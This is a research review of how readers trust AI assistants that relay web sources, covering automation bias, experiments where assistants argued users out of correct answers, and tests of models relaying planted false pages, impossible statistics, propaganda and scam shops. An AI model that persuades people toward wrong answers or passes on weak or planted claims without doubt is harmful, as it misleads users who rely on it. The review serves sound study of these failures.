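Surveys find that most people do not trust AI as a source of news. In the Reuters Institute survey, 20% of respondents said they trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% said they trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44% said they trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news.

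People can distrust AI and still believe what it writes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. An advance warning about AI-generated information lowered general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

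The label also made little difference when an AI was correcting a false belief. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories with 955 people. It persuaded them about as well whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Esther Boissin, who worked on the study, concludes that people responded to the content rather than the label.

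If content matters more than the label, an assistant may affect belief mainly through how it rewrites its sources. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports a test with two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. Participants read either the originals or versions that had passed through a long chain of AI systems. They rated the AI-processed versions of both texts as more credible. They also rated the cautious text's confidence as more appropriate after processing, at an average of 4.74 against 3.72 for the original. Their intentions to act did not change to match. A long chain probably exaggerates the effect of one summary, but the result suggests that an assistant could transfer credibility to the spray page just by tidying its prose.

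Buying decisions show a similar contrast between stated trust and behaviour. Most Americans say they don't trust AI, but Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes University of California, San Diego, research in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human-written one. However, the AI and the humans wrote different words, so the AI summaries may simply have made the products sound better.

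Li and Aral's finding is compatible with the worry about weak sources, because their experiment measures the average effect of an AI label, and an average can fall while belief in the worst claims rises. Suppose that people reading two pages directly would rate a claim from a children's hospital at 6 out of 7 and a claim from an unsigned page at 2, for an average of 4. Now suppose an assistant relays both claims in the same tone and people rate each at 3.8. Average trust has fallen slightly, but readers now trust the unsigned page's claim 1.8 points more and the hospital's 2.2 points less, and they no longer distinguish between the two sources.

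These numbers are invented, but Lin and Zhang found a similar pattern for true and false claims. They showed 433 people correct and incorrect science texts, with and without a label saying that AI had generated them. The label made the correct texts less credible and the incorrect ones more credible. They had not expected the second effect, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study also used social media texts labeled as written by AI, whereas an assistant presents itself as relaying what it found elsewhere.

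### What no one has varied together

Testing whether an assistant lends credibility to weak sources requires varying both how a claim reaches the reader and how good its original source is. None of the main experiments varies both.

| Study | Delivery | Original source | Truth of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | AI or ordinary search label | Links all valid, or one bad | Same text in every group |
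| Ding and colleagues | With or without citations | Links relevant or random | Depends on participants' questions |
| Hoq and colleagues | No assessment, bias rating or AI verdict | Headlines of different political leanings | Not controlled |
| Liao and Sundar | More or less conversational | Not varied | All false |
| Lin and Zhang | With or without an AI label | Not varied | True and false |

Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, come closest to varying the quality of the source, but they vary whether the link works and fits the answer. The unsigned page about the spray would count as a valid citation in either experiment, because its address works, it is about the right product, and it says what the assistant says it does. Lin and Zhang come closest to a crossed design, but they vary whether a claim is true, which is separate from source quality because a weak source can be right by luck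 and a strong one can be wrong.

None of these experiments tests every combination of source quality and delivery, so they can't show whether a parent would believe the claim about the spray more after hearing it from an assistant than after reading the page. They also can't show whether the assistant narrows the gap in belief between that page and a children's hospital, or whether naming the page would restore that gap. A narrower gap is plausible because readers reward citations they haven't opened, respond to a friendly manner and find AI-processed prose more credible. But an assistant might also widen the gap, for example by pointing out that the page names no author, which the parent would have overlooked.

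Readers may be right to believe a claim more when an AI assistant relays it, because the assistant may be good at separating sound pages from weak ones. To show that a clear rise in belief was a mistake, a study would also have to measure how well the assistant does this.

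## Whether readers check, and what makes them check

Wrongly believing a relayed claim does less harm if the reader checks it before acting on it. But checking takes effort, and people use assistants partly to save effort. Few readers will check everything, so much depends on whether they check when the assistant is wrong. Researchers first studied this problem in aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over some of the monitoring.

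### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied cockpit computers in the 1990s, called the problem automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system did not report it. In an error of commission, they follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Suppose a regulator has warned against the cleaning spray. A parent makes an error of omission if the assistant doesn't mention the warning and the parent never looks for one, and an error of commission if the assistant calls the spray safe and the parent uses it.

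Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared the errors of 80 students in a simulated flight. Half had the help of a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), response rates were far lower among students with the computer than among those who relied on their instruments alone.

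*Automation* describes a comparison of how people handled identical events with and without an aid. The aid caused errors of omission, but people who had it did modestly better on all the events where it made no mistake. Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced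 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Feeling responsible for the outcome may also help. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful pilots are also the ones who feel accountable. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues they had expected but that were not there, so people's reports of what they checked may also be unreliable.

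### Physicians and planted errors

Language models give advice in fluent, confident prose, which could make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed did not test directly. There is better evidence that people who have learned about the weaknesses of language models still follow the models' mistaken advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for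 three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

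These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

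The trial had no group without AI training, so it can't show whether the training reduced the loss. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone or only missed the help that correct recommendations gave the others. The mammogram figures are ambiguous in the same way, since they compare right suggestions with wrong ones.

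In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source would have had the same effect on the physicians. The trial can't rule this out, because all the recommendations came from ChatGPT.

Researchers could settle the question by giving another group the same recommendations, with the same three errors word for word, under a senior colleague's name. They would also need a group that received the error-free version under that name, in case physicians pay more attention to colleagues. If the errors lower scores by as many points under the colleague's name as under ChatGPT's, Zwaan and colleagues are right. If they lower scores more under ChatGPT's name, automation bias explains the difference.

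The answer affects what a hospital should do. If physicians defer to machines in particular, training them to doubt machines might help. If they would follow any error that looks authoritative, it makes more sense to let fewer errors reach them, or to make errors easier to spot whatever their source.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

Someone who uses an assistant regularly might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

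The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows the share who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

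| Participant's original answer | Feedback | Assistant always right so far | Assistant always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Correct and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Correct and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the track record made no measurable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since the two groups had only 97 people between them. The 48% in the last row is the share of people who gave up a correct answer in their fifth conversation, after four with an assistant that was wrong every time. They had started that conversation about 95% sure of their answer, on average, and had been told beforehand that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

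Feedback helped people resist the bad assistant, but it also made them more likely to accept a mistake by the good one. Among participants who had seen the assistant confirmed right four times, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't seen that confirmation. This result is probably more relevant to everyday use than the 48%, because few people would keep using an assistant they knew was always wrong. A parent who has seen fevers pass as the assistant predicted is in much the same position when it makes its first mistake about a spray.

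Some participants without feedback seem to have noticed the assistant's errors without acting on them. When Jones and colleagues asked how often the assistant had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, yet they had followed both equally often. Asking people how reliable they find an assistant may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they follow its errors.

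People were better at telling whether the assistant was right when they had started out confident. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. On questions where participants were unsure, whether it was right made no detectable difference. This is a problem because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know.

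Credibility transfer explains only part of the high persuasion rates. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make false claims, so participants were responding to its arguments as well as its authority. A separate condition came closer to isolating authority by showing participants only a single line stating which answer the LLM assistant gave as correct, with no reasons. Without feedback, 16% to 19% gave up a correct answer they were confident about. That is more than the roughly 3% expected from chance switching, but well below the 48% and 38% who did so after a conversation.

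The fourth experiment comes closest to making the comparison that the physician trial lacked. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all the conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. In the final conversation, when the advisor argued for a wrong answer, the AI persuaded participants 63% of the time and humans persuaded them 33% of the time.

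Nobody told participants whether their advisor was an AI or a person. Nearly all of those talking to the AI worked it out, but about half of those talking to a person also thought they had an AI. Among those talking to a person, the ones who thought so were persuaded about as often as the ones who did not (51% and 47%). This suggests that the AI's advantage came from what it wrote, in messages about four times as long, rather than from greater trust in AI. The result partly supports Zwaan and colleagues, since believing that the advice came from an AI seems to have made little difference. But the same wrong answer had more effect when it came from the AI, because the AI argued for it better than people did.

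### Checking when the web is one click away

Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, but someone at home can open another tab. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

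Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited a website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit a website. Participants were not measurably more likely to visit one when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

Participants were also poor at judging which answers to doubt. They were more likely to reject an answer when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. This helped when the chatbot was wrong, but it also led them to reject correct answers, and overall it slightly lowered accuracy.

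When participants checked, they nearly always ran their own search. The chatbot's links made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Low click-through from AI answers, as in the Reuters Institute survey, is therefore weak evidence that people do not check answers, but better evidence that they do not check whether the cited page supports the answer.

Visiting more websites did not make participants more accurate, and the choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. A quick search could easily turn up the same mistake, and participants often treated one agreeing source as enough. Most everyday questions are easier to check, but the spray is also a hard case, because a parent who searches for it will find the unsigned page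 that the assistant read. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by other researchers in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

Participants who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, and the paper suggests this as a way to check. However, individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they used more AI tools than usual. The higher scores may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults several tools rather than the consulting itself. A second assistant is also a poor check if it has read the same page as the first.

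The experiment included a friendlier version of the chatbot, which used emojis and enthusiastic remarks. People agreed with its wrong answers more often than with the neutral version's. Friendliness probably raised agreement with right answers too, since the estimated increase was almost as large (0.66 in log-odds, against 0.72 for wrong answers) and narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers, however, treat the effect as specific to wrong answers.

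In surveys, most people say they sometimes check what AI tells them. *When Should I Trust This?* reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its responses, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI provided. Asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common. About 59% said they checked to make sure information was accurate for their own use, and 39% because the subject was important or high-stakes.

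Records of real conversations show some of this checking. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of users' next messages asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. This measure is partial because the records don't show clicks or searches elsewhere. They also don't show whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether users questioned the wrong ones.

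Users who questioned answers tended to do so repeatedly. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70.6% of the relevant answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. Technical advice often gives the user quick feedback, because a program either runs or fails. That would fit Jones and colleagues' finding that people adjust their trust when they can see who was right.

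Most of the answers gave users little to inspect. As the first section reported, 31.9% appealed to outside authority and 1.33% contained a web address. In a small audit, only about two-thirds of the apparent appeals to authority were real, so the corrected share is about 21%, still around 16 times the share with a web address. Users who wanted support for a claim often had to ask the chatbot for it, and a chatbot that has misread a page may repeat the mistake.

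### What a prompt to check costs

A warning that makes people doubt every answer will almost always lead them to accept fewer wrong answers, but they will also refuse more right ones. For example, an assistant might give 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. If a warning on every answer lowers acceptance of the wrong ones by 30 percentage points and of the right ones by 5, readers will accept 30 fewer wrong answers but refuse 45 more right ones. The warning is then worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer is at least one and a half times as harmful as refusing a right one. That is probably true of advice about using a spray around an infant, but probably not of a film recommendation.

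More generally, let *q* be the share of answers that are right, *x* the drop in acceptance of wrong answers and *y* the drop in acceptance of right ones. Let *H* be the harm of following a wrong answer divided by the harm of refusing a right one. A prompt helps, leaving aside the time it takes, when

(1 − *q*)*xH* > *qy*

As an assistant becomes more accurate, *q* rises and the condition becomes harder to meet. A general warning that was useful with an unreliable assistant can therefore do more harm than good with a more accurate one.

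Labels showing an AI's confidence do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. The researchers showed some people a label, percentage, speech bubble or sentence expressing high or low confidence, and assigned the confidence level regardless of whether the answer was right.

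People rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence signals at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those with low-confidence signals at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the signal affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If a chatbot always signalled high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, these figures imply that the gap in ratings would roughly double, to 0.3 points. Wrong answers would still average about 3.5, which is above the middle of the scale. Telling people whether the answer was correct had a far larger effect. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust fell by 1.42 points when they learned the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned it was right.

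Such signals take up almost none of readers' time, but a mistaken one can lead them to reject a correct answer. Readers may also rely on the signals instead of checking. One person interviewed for the same paper took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so there was no need to check it again. The paper cites an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

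Making sources easier to see changes how people read them. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with help from an AI that searched the web. Everyone had access to the same details about each source, but in one of four layouts: a list that stayed hidden until the reader opened it, cards that appeared when the reader pointed at a citation, a list at the foot of each answer, or a sidebar that lined up each source with the text citing it.

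People with the hidden list spent an average of 69 seconds reading the sources themselves, compared with 52 for the sidebar, 41 for the footer and 23 for the pop-up cards. Perhaps people who opened the list had already decided to read, while the cards showed enough of a source to satisfy people who saw them. These times are short for sessions that typically lasted about 23 minutes, even though participants had to cite at least four sources. Someone with an ordinary question would have less reason to read the sources.

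He and Liu also used a language model to score the essays for critical thinking. People using the sidebar scored lower than those with the hidden list when there were few citations, but higher when there were many. Based on the published coefficients, the sidebar's advantage began at very roughly 18 citations per session. The average session had about 26, so the benefit at that level was modest. The sidebar also seemed less useful to people when there were few sources. None of the layouts significantly changed trust. The experiment did not vary whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't show whether any layout would help a reader catch a mistake.

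A stronger approach is to make people stop and think before they accept an answer. Biswas and Lin, summarising earlier experiments, note that this "cognitive forcing" may reduce over-reliance but takes effort. Liao and Sundar tested one version, a compulsory checking button. It lowered trust, but every answer in their experiment was false, so its effect on trust in true answers is unknown.

In another version, people commit to their own answer before they see the assistant's. All participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did this, and many still changed their minds. In the fourth experiment, where participants were about 90% confident in their original answers, the AI persuaded 78% of them in the final conversation when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Deciding first may still have helped somewhat, since no group saw the AI's answer first for comparison. It is likely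 to help most when people know something about the subject. A parent who has never heard of the spray can only guess, so they have little reason to defend their answer.

Organisations can also change what they expect of their staff. *Check the box!* reports that in flight-simulator experiments, making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias. Teaching people about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system also helped. Working in crews did not, so a second person does not protect against the bias if both defer to the same machine. Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable without changing their behaviour, which suggests that the effect of accountability is not dependable. These measures suit a hospital or an airline better than a parent at home, who already has good reason to get the answer right.

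A warning would lead readers to refuse far fewer right answers if it appeared mainly on the answers that need checking. In the earlier example, suppose the assistant attaches its warning to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and each warning has the same effect as before. Readers would then accept 24 fewer wrong answers and refuse four or five more right ones, compared with 30 and 45 when every answer carries a warning. They would also see 170 warnings rather than 1,000, so they might take each one more seriously. But this works only if the assistant can tell which of its answers rest on weak sources.

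## How well AI models judge the sources they relay

It is harder for an AI model to notice that a source is weak while writing an answer than to find the source's flaw when asked. Even models that can find the flaw often don't look for it as they write.

### A flaw that models catch when asked

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, placed language models in a simulated workplace chat where four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, an investment team wants to know what percentage of customers a software company keeps. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report gives 82%, an executive at another firm has heard 80%, and the team's own analyst calculates 49%. The partner asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. Two other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley ran more than a million trials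 on six models: three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

The main comparison changes only how the analyst supports the figure. In the simplest version, the analyst says only that a model produced it. In a fuller version, the analyst describes 18 months of sales records covering 2,400 accounts. A third version adds a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%, which is plausible for that many accounts. A fourth gives the interval as 48.97% to 49.03%, which is impossible because that precision would require around ten million accounts. Another version replaces the description of the method with technical jargon that doesn't fit the task.

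Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the assistant's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other three. An index of 0 means the assistant adopted the others' average, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In this example *c* is 82.3. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown the impossible interval, it remarked in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range gives an index of (53.5 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3), or about 0.865.

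That example is more extreme than the average, but the average shows the same pattern. When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, describing the method greatly increased the analyst's influence, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% as much further increase. Yet when Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time.

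The disease scenario is the most convincing support for the conclusion. An epidemiologist reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which is higher than the measurement error in such data allows. Five of the six models usually caught this when they saw the claim alone. In the chat, all six gave the epidemiologist more influence with the 0.97 figure than with a realistic 0.71. The advertising scenario depends on a p-value that is slightly too small for the design of the experiment. The models seldom spotted this even when asked, so the scenario is weak evidence that they fail to use an ability they have.

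In the retention scenario, some models did better than the headline result suggests. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics. They calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate, averaged over all the ways the four sources could agree or disagree. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 60% of the influence with no statistics, 60% with impossible ones and 72% with valid ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed nearly the same pattern. One could argue that impossible statistics should earn less credit than none, since reporting an impossible interval gives readers a reason to doubt the analyst.

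The models also gave the ill-fitting jargon hardly more weight than a bare claim, so they do some filtering. They respond to whether an analysis sounds competent, and much less reliably to whether its numbers are possible. If they treat web pages the same way, they will give little weight to a page that merely calls the cleaning spray safe, but much more to one that describes a year-long trial in 2,400 homes, even if nobody ran the trial.

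Pradhan and Goley examined the two open models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. A probe for sound versus unsuitable methods, trained on one scenario, also worked on the others, scoring 0.83 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for possible versus impossible numbers averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the model was given the claim alone, but 0.52 and 0.56 when the claim was part of the chat. This suggests that the models usually don't check the numbers in the chat, rather than checking them and overruling the result. However, a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and Sonnet's remark about the interval shows that a model sometimes does check.

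### Asking the model to be more careful

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models three different instructions. The first, to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, had no useful effect. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third listed the exact checks that would expose the flaws. The table gives the index for a lone dissenting source, first with impossible statistics and then with valid ones.

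| Model | No extra instruction | Told to verify statistics | Given the exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
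| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism", because every model that grew less trusting of impossible statistics also grew less trusting of valid ones. Sonnet fits this description well. When told to verify the statistics, it lowered its trust in both kinds by about the same amount, and the gap between them shrank from 0.08 to 0.06.

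But a filter can be useful even if it lowers trust in good sources, as long as it lowers trust in bad ones more, so the conclusion is too pessimistic. The instruction to verify cut Opus's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05. The list of exact checks widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, although in three of them it did so mostly by raising trust in the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley point out that this list is unrealistic, because whoever writes an assistant's instructions won't know in advance which flaw a source will have. Of the two practical instructions, only the one to verify statistics made a substantial difference, and only in one model.

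### Judging a source by its name

Models can also judge a source by who published it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with equivalent content but different sources, and asked which was better. Several models strongly preferred some sources over others, and these models tended to rank the sources similarly.

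These preferences are often sensible. The models chose a paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. And if two stories are equivalent and the model has to pick one, the outlet is the only basis for choosing. More worryingly, in tests with real news articles, the outlet influenced the models' choices more than the content did. Instructions to disregard the source mostly failed.

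Models also treat the same source differently depending on how it is named. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the organisation's handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit models' reliance on names by choosing one similar to a trusted outlet's. They tested mostly small models, several of them from 2024, but preferences were stronger in the larger ones, so newer models may still have the problem.

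In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested how an outlet's name affects whether a model that reads images judges it credible. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the masthead, and asked the model whether each screenshot came from a credible, trustworthy news source. The model's odds of answering yes were about 550 to 1 under the New York Times masthead and about 1 to 100 under the National Enquirer's. Across eight outlets, the model's ranking closely matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets (rank correlation 0.88). The largest mismatch was the Daily Mail, which the model considered credible and the site rates poorly.

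The outlet's name affected the verdict about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality did, and a respected outlet still got a favourable verdict when its article showed obvious signs of poor sourcing. Liao and Cao treat this as a reliability failure. But they asked about the news source rather than the article, and one badly sourced story doesn't make a good newspaper unreliable. An assistant would be wrong to apply the same verdict to the story's claims, but this experiment doesn't show that it would do so.

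Knowing outlets' reputations helps an assistant choose between the New York Times and the National Enquirer, but it helps little with the page about the spray, which has no author and no reputation. To judge that page, the assistant has to notice what is missing from it.

### When only one page makes the claim

Guerra and colleagues directly tested how well models judge sources by planting one page of invented claims on each of 56 little-covered topics. The planted pages surfaced in 31% of the 504 answers, but that figure reflects search as well as judgement, because a model can't relay a page that its search never finds. How the models handled the pages they used is better evidence of their judgement.

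The assistant used the page's content in 149 answers, with or without a link. It attached a warning or hedge to 40 of them (26.8%), by a generous count that accepted phrases such as "not yet confirmed". The other 109 relayed the invented claim without expressing any doubt.

When the question sounded sceptical, the assistants flagged 18 of the 44 answers that used the page (41%), compared with 14 of 55 (25%) when it sounded excited and 8 of 50 (16%) when it was neutral. ChatGPT flagged more than half of its answers to sceptical questions, but Gemini flagged under a third. People who already had doubts were therefore the most likely to get a warning, and a parent who simply asks whether the spray is safe would be in the group least likely to get one.

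The claims were deliberately harmless, such as one that small aircraft at an air show are always painted red. Assistants may be more careful about a product used around infants, though how often the page surfaced did not measurably differ between health topics and the rest. Guerra and colleagues also tested only false claims, with no matching set of true claims that appear on just one page, so their results don't show whether the assistants warned more often about false claims than about true ones. But when a claim has a single unknown source, a reader would want to know that the evidence is thin whether or not the claim is true.

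### Propaganda that fact-checkers already know

Assistants seem to do much better on falsehoods that others have already examined. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

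In July 2026, researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it rejected the story at the beginning, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as muddled if it met only some of these conditions.

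The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. They debunked more than half of the stories overall, but Google's did so most of the time while Bing's usually failed. NPR also compared how often each kind of tool left a false story completely unchallenged, which for ordinary search meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots did this less often than search engines, and AI summaries did it more often. This standard is lenient towards search engines, since one sound link on the page is enough to pass, which makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive.

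Some chatbots appraised their sources, as the answer about the spray does. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. Others gave warnings too late in the answer to be much use. Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Its answer first mentioned that no official source confirmed the story in the sixth paragraph, then repeated this at the end.

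Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. The sample is small, and because it contains only false stories, a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, by Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), measures the credibility of the sites that four chat assistants cite. The researchers gave the assistants 100 claims, most of them already debunked by fact-checkers, on topics prone to misinformation, such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They then looked up the credibility of each cited site, mainly in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

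| Assistant | Credible citations | Non-credible citations | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Non-credible sites were a small share of the citations, but an assistant that cites more sources has more chances to include one. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about 6, which helps explain why so many more of GPT-5's conversations included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them Russian propaganda outlets. Whether the user wanted to check a claim or to confirm it made only a small difference.

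These ratings assess the site, not how an assistant uses it, so an answer that cites a propaganda outlet in order to refute it counts against the assistant. Vykopal and colleagues also excluded unrated sites. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the audit can't detect the problem with the spray, because an assistant could rely on an unsigned, unrated page without losing points.

### Shops that don't exist

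Shopping falls between these cases because well-known brands have plenty of coverage and their imitators have little. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it.

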